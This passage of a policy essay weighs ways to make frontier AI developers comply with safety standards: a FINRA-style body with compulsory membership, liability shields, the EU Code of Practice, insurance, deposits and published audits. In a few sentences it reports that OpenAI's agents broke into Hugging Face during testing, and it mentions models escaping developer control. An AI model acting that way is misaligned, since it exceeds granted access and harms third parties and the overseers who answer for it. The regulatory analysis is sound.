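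The incentive is very different at the compulsory stage. Suppose American customers bring in half of a developer's $68 billion in yearly sales. Losing them for a year would cost $34 billion, so even a 6 percent chance of that loss would outweigh a delay costing $2 billion. The law would create nearly all of this incentive, and the standards body would only decide who had passed.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones. A developer has more reason to help design the tests now if it expects them to become compulsory next year than if it expects them to stay voluntary. Hassabis wrote only that formal rules "could quickly follow".

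Other leaders wanted the state involved from the start. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Hassabis's plan with those of his main rivals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model immediately. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for "more than voluntary commitments".

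### A regulator that every frontier developer must join

In April 2026, before the freeze, the legal researcher Mark Thomas proposed a supervised self-regulatory organization for AI that would work much like FINRA, with compulsory membership. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the structure and called it a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a version that would report to the SEC. The White House never turned its draft into an order, so the supervised body remains a proposal.

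Thomas (2026) proposes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress require membership of any company with a model that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, a level that only a handful of models on the market reach. The supervising agency, not the members, would update that threshold. Thomas would build the agency from the part of the Commerce Department that already tests models.

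Such a body would raise every term on the right side of the compliance condition. Membership would be worth as much as a developer's whole business, since no frontier developer could lawfully operate without it. Fines would be legally enforceable. Violations would be more likely to be punished because the body's inspectors would audit models throughout their life, including those used only internally, and the agency could prosecute if the body did not. Thomas also expects members to press for enforcement against one another, because each rule burdens some companies more than others, and the less burdened companies will want it enforced.

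Thomas also addresses the risk that a body writes one set of rules and then stops. The agency that oversees the electricity grid can order its private standards body to propose a rule on a given subject, but it cannot write the rule itself if the proposal is poor. The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas would give the AI supervisor both powers, so it could request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate.

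Google's version would be less strict at first. Each developer would follow its own published framework, and a professional audit firm would check once a year whether it had done so. Testing models against common standards would come later. The early audits would therefore resemble Responsible Care's, which had no discernible average effect on emissions.

Some of this could start before Congress acts. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets companies make certain voluntary agreements without antitrust liability, to sponsor an early version of the body. The government could then buy AI only from developers that meet the body's standards. If federal contracts made up 3 percent of a $68 billion company's sales, losing them would cost about $2 billion a year, roughly as much as one 30-day delay. That would be a real incentive, but a weak one for a company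 with few federal customers.

### A shield against lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes rewarding developers that join and leaving the rest free to stay out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a scheme in which a government commission licenses private certifiers. A developer chooses a certifier, meets its safety and security standards and undergoes a yearly audit. In return, people harmed when a customer misuses the developer's model cannot sue the developer for damages. The certifier can withdraw this protection if the developer breaks the standards, and the protection never covers recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

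V is then the value of the legal shield, which only the state can provide. Ball defends the shield mainly by comparing AI developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue when a criminal uses their lines. AI has even more possible uses than a telephone, so without the shield juries could hold its developer responsible for almost anything. Critics can answer that lawsuits are one of the few existing pressures on developers to prevent misuse, and that a lax certifier would remove that pressure without replacing it.

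Under Ball's proposal, the commission can therefore punish a lax certifier by revoking its license, which also takes the shield away from every developer it certifies, including the careful ones. Suppose the shield is worth $300 million a year and a lenient certifier costs $50 million a year less to satisfy than a strict one. Looking one year ahead, a developer should choose the strict certifier if the lenient one is at least about 17 percentage points more likely to lose its license. Thomas points out a weakness in this plan. Ball also wants certifiers for small niches, and a certifier with one or two members has hardly any careful companies to press a careless one.

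The shield would have done little about the break-ins of 2026. It covers misuse by customers, but OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. Ball would leave developers fully liable for such incidents. A certifier could still withdraw the shield over careless testing, so the threat of losing it might indirectly influence internal conduct. The offer may also attract the wrong companies, as Responsible Care did, since a shield is worth most to a developer whose customers do the most harm. Only a strict entry standard would keep such a developer out.

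California's SB 813 is the bill closest to Ball's plan. It would let licensed private bodies verify AI companies, which would get legal benefits in return. It was still pending in April 2026.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU already has a scheme that rewards companies for signing up. Its AI Act puts duties on every company that offers general-purpose models in the EU, and heavier ones on those with the most advanced models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they comply. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). They could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *AI developers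 see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets its remaining duties. The Commission had offered legal certainty as a reason to sign, but Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list either. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

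Signing the Code is probably worth much less than the Act's penalties. The maximum fine is 3 percent of yearly sales, or about $2 billion for a company with $68 billion in sales. Suppose signing reduces any fine by a quarter and the company sees a 10 percent chance of a maximum fine in a given year. Signing is then worth about $50 million a year, plus any savings on paperwork. But withdrawing doesn't remove the risk of a fine, because a developer that leaves the Code still has to obey the Act for as long as it sells in Europe. A newspaper that left the Press Complaints Commission, by contrast, no longer had to follow its rules.

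The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the break-ins as the rules' first test. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that the EU's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic and that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. Some argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing before release. If they are right, the heaviest penalty available does not cover the conduct that led to the break-ins. By December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

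OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code, so signing did not keep the Commission away. This is a strength of the Code, because a signature that excused break-ins would protect the companies and harm the public. Nobody can tell whether signatories get smaller fines until the Commission fines somebody.

### Insurers, customers and cloud providers

Private firms could make membership valuable without a new law by refusing to deal with non-members or charging them more. SAFA has not launched, so nobody can require membership yet, but some parts of such an arrangement already exist.

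Insurers already cover some AI risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. An insurer could treat SAFA membership the way the nuclear industry's insurer treats membership of the operators' institute. But American law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance, while a large AI developer can go without. Insurers also struggle to judge risks that change quickly. Thomas notes that cybersecurity insurers failed for decades to make their customers safer. They succeeded in recent years mainly by requiring basic measures such as a second login step and prompt software updates. Thomas concludes that insurance can reduce the worst practices, but that rules for frontier AI need to identify the best ones.

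Large customers can ask for proof of good practice, and developers have already responded. Anthropic, for example, obtained certification in 2025 under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. A bank or hospital that required SAFA membership in its contracts would raise V by the value of those contracts. Any single customer may lawfully set that condition, but a joint refusal by many to buy from non-members could be an illegal boycott. Customers would also press mainly for protection against their own losses, and much less for care during tests they never see.

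Cloud providers have the most power, since a developer without computers cannot train or sell anything, but they also have the least reason to use it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models themselves, so refusing to serve a competitor would look like an attack on it. Refusing a developer as large as Anthropic would also mean giving up some of their biggest sales. Thomas would have Congress order cloud companies to host foreign models only if they are approved, which would leave the companies no choice and remove most of the antitrust risk.

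### Money posted in advance

The New York Stock Exchange could punish a dishonest broker because it controlled the sale of his seat. A standards body for AI developers could do something similar by requiring each member to deposit money with a neutral bank and forfeit it for a serious breach. This would give members more to lose without requiring a new law, though courts would have to enforce the deposit contract.

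If a breach saves a member $850 million and has a 50 percent chance of being punished, deterring it requires a punishment of $1.7 billion in lost membership benefits and penalties. If the only benefit of membership is threat information worth $50 million, the member has to put down a deposit of $1.65 billion. An honest member gets the deposit back, but if the money earns 4 percent in the bank and would earn 8 percent in the business, the deposit costs the member $66 million a year.

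The contract would have to stop a member from breaking a rule, resigning and collecting its deposit the next day. The body could hold the deposit for a year after a resignation and finish any investigation in that time. It should also give forfeited money to someone other than the members, who would otherwise profit from finding a rival guilty.

A deposit gives members a reason to stay honest, but it gives nobody a reason to join, which is a large weakness. Brokers paid for seats to get access to the trading floor, and SAFA has no equivalent to offer. A deposit also has to grow with the gain from cheating, so a flat $1.65 billion would shut out any startup. The body could charge 2.5 percent of sales, but a young company with $200 million in sales would then post only $5 million, even if its model were as dangerous as Anthropic's. The plans by Thomas, Ball and Google do not include a deposit.

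### Audits published by name

An auditor could also publish its verdict on each company by name, so that customers, staff and investors could react. This would not require state power. METR already reviews Anthropic this way on a small scale, but only with the company's consent.

Google's plan, by contrast, would send audit reports to the regulator in confidence, and a company could see the findings and propose corrections before its report was final. Google argues that publication could help attackers and expose trade secrets. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, propose a compromise in which the public would see ratings, the company would see the detailed findings, and only officials with clearance would see the details of dangerous capabilities. Publishing ratings would keep most of the pressure that publication puts on companies while giving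 attackers little useful information.

If an auditor publishes ratings only for members, membership can become less attractive, because a member with a poor rating looks worse than an outsider with none. The auditor could correct this by also naming every developer that refused an audit and testing outsiders' models once they are on sale.

The table sets out what each scheme would add and how far it had got by early December 2026.

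| Scheme | Main effect on the condition | Does it need the state? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests before release | Raises V through prestige | No | SAFA plans to support outside tests |
| Tests as a condition of US sales | Raises V to the value of the US market | Yes | Idea |
| Supervised body with compulsory membership | Raises p, V and F | Yes | Idea; White House draft stalled |
| Private certifiers with a legal shield | Raises V | Yes | Idea; similar California bill pending in April |
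| EU Code of Practice | Raises V slightly; the AI Act supplies F | Yes | In operation |
| Insurance for members | Raises V | Only to make cover compulsory | Some AI insurance exists, but not for SAFA members |
| Customers that require membership | Raises V | No | Certificates exist, but not for SAFA members |
| Cloud providers that refuse non-members | Raises V to most of the business | In practice, yes | Idea |
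| Forfeitable deposit | Raises F | Only courts | Idea |
| Audits published by name | Raises p, and V if outsiders are named too | No | METR's reviews, with the company's consent |

### Would the largest companies run it?

The companies calling for a regulator already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to deal with one. Startups and open-source developers would find it much harder, as Axios points out, and critics fear the rules would entrench the leading companies. That risk is greater when a body has few members. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy notes that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI body might start with only a handful. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* raises another concern, that Google is helping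 to decide what counts as an AI problem.

Thomas would give independent members a majority of two or three seats on the board, as at FINRA, where 12 public governors sit with ten from the industry. Companies would elect the industry members rather than each holding a seat. A new independent member would need majority support from both the independent and the industry members. Funding would come from a charge on computing providers, which would pass it on to every AI user, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. Hoefer would not let members decide who has to join, and would end any compulsory scheme after five years unless Congress voted to renew it.

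The funding rule is the most convincing of these safeguards, because it removes a real means of influence. Board majorities are weaker protection. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry at FINRA about "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change and gradually pull the board away from the public's. They would go further and let only non-industry money pay for writing the standards. They would also tie companies' funding to the access they give to their models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

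Thomas responds to the fear that compliance would hurt startups by arguing that it would add little to the billions of dollars frontier models already cost in computing. That is fair for a company that trains its own frontier model, but it doesn't help a developer that gives its model away and earns little from it. Such a developer also can't monitor users or stop them from removing safeguards. Thomas would have the government keep a register of approved open models, tested at public expense, and require companies that offered those models to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. But Thomas would give these companies no part in the private body, whereas Hassabis wants open-source representatives on its board, so Hassabis's plan answers the objection better on that point.

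### Is FINRA a good model?

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring the firms that pay its bills over small investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also has the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label, but FINRA had applied it to none in the first year. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers, but it used public records that FINRA also had.

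Bennett's complaint illustrates the compliance condition. For a large firm that does not expect expulsion, only the fine counts, and p × F is smaller than C. An AI body would find it even harder to threaten expulsion, since it might have only a dozen members, all of them important to the economy. Thomas answers that a small membership is also easier to watch. Bernard Madoff could hide his fraud among thousands of brokers, but a frontier developer could not hide among so few members. Thomas adds that scandals have improved FINRA, which created a whistleblower office after Madoff. A new body could adopt such reforms from the start, though it would also face new problems that existing reforms don't address.

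Some of those problems would come from the technology. Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA inspection has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The science of testing is also immature, and a certificate describes a model at one moment, while developers keep changing their models. They recommend certifying a company's processes and monitoring continuously instead. That is sensible while tests are weak, but it brings back a problem with Responsible Care, whose auditors could approve a company that had a good system but bad results.

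An article published by the Cato Institute argues that Congress cannot simply copy FINRA, because the more power a private regulator has, the more closely courts will require the government to control it. Since the 1930s, FINRA has gradually come under more federal control and become slower. Courts have not rejected the model outright. Hoefer reports that FINRA changed its expulsion rules after the Alpine case and that a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026.

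Cato instead proposes several small bodies, each under an agency that knows the risk. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and another for biology to the health department. These bodies would test models and set standards, while only the government could block a release or impose a penalty. This arrangement would be easier to defend in court. But one frontier model can help with both hacking and pathogens, so its developer would face several sets of tests, and neither agency is well suited to deal with a model that escapes its developer's control. Cato would have the Commerce Department's testing center handle questions that span these areas, such as which models count as frontier.

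### Developers beyond reach

Hassabis would apply the tests to all frontier models, "no matter their country of origin". This could work for foreign developers that sell through American companies, because Congress could forbid cloud hosts and software companies from offering untested foreign models. Thomas argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. Foreign developers would follow the rules but have no vote, like foreign companies that list on American exchanges.

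The threat is much weaker against a Chinese company that gives away its weights. Such a company may earn little from American hosts, so most of the penalty would fall on the hosts and their customers, and individuals could still download the model. Kahn points out that a foreign government building a model for its army would not care about the American market at all. Kahn also suggests that strict American tests might still become the world's standard, much as many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. Google hopes for agreements under which countries accept each other's approvals. But Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies would let an American body paid for by American companies judge international standards, and they propose reserving seats for allied governments.

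### Is improvised pressure the real alternative?

Thomas thinks critics should compare a FINRA for AI with what would happen if Congress and the companies created no regulator. In that case, Thomas expects the government to step in anyway when a model frightens it, as it did in June, and developers to have to negotiate without rules again. Kahn is less enthusiastic about the FINRA model but concludes that it may be the closest thing to regulation that the current administration will allow.

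Avoiding another freeze would add something to V, though less than advocates imply. Suppose a freeze of two and a half weeks costs a company of Anthropic's size about $1.2 billion, the same as a delay of that length that stopped all its growth. If one release in five would otherwise face a freeze, avoiding that risk is worth about $240 million per release. That would offset the cost of a delay of three or four days, far short of 30. Membership would need other benefits, or the body would have to run most of its tests while the developer was still finishing the model.

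A freeze also deters carelessness only if careful companies are less likely to suffer one. The June controls followed a competitor's report, and there was no published standard that Anthropic could have met beforehand. The government acted quickly, which counts in favor of improvising when a model is dangerous. But other developers could learn little from the case about how to avoid similar controls, whereas a supervised body could give them that guidance.

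Even a supervised body could not rule out another improvised freeze. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor would be open to political pressure. Thomas relies on the private board for independence, since the president could not remove its members, but the Commerce Department would still have its export controls. Developers could count on membership as protection only if Congress limited when officials could block a model that had passed the tests.
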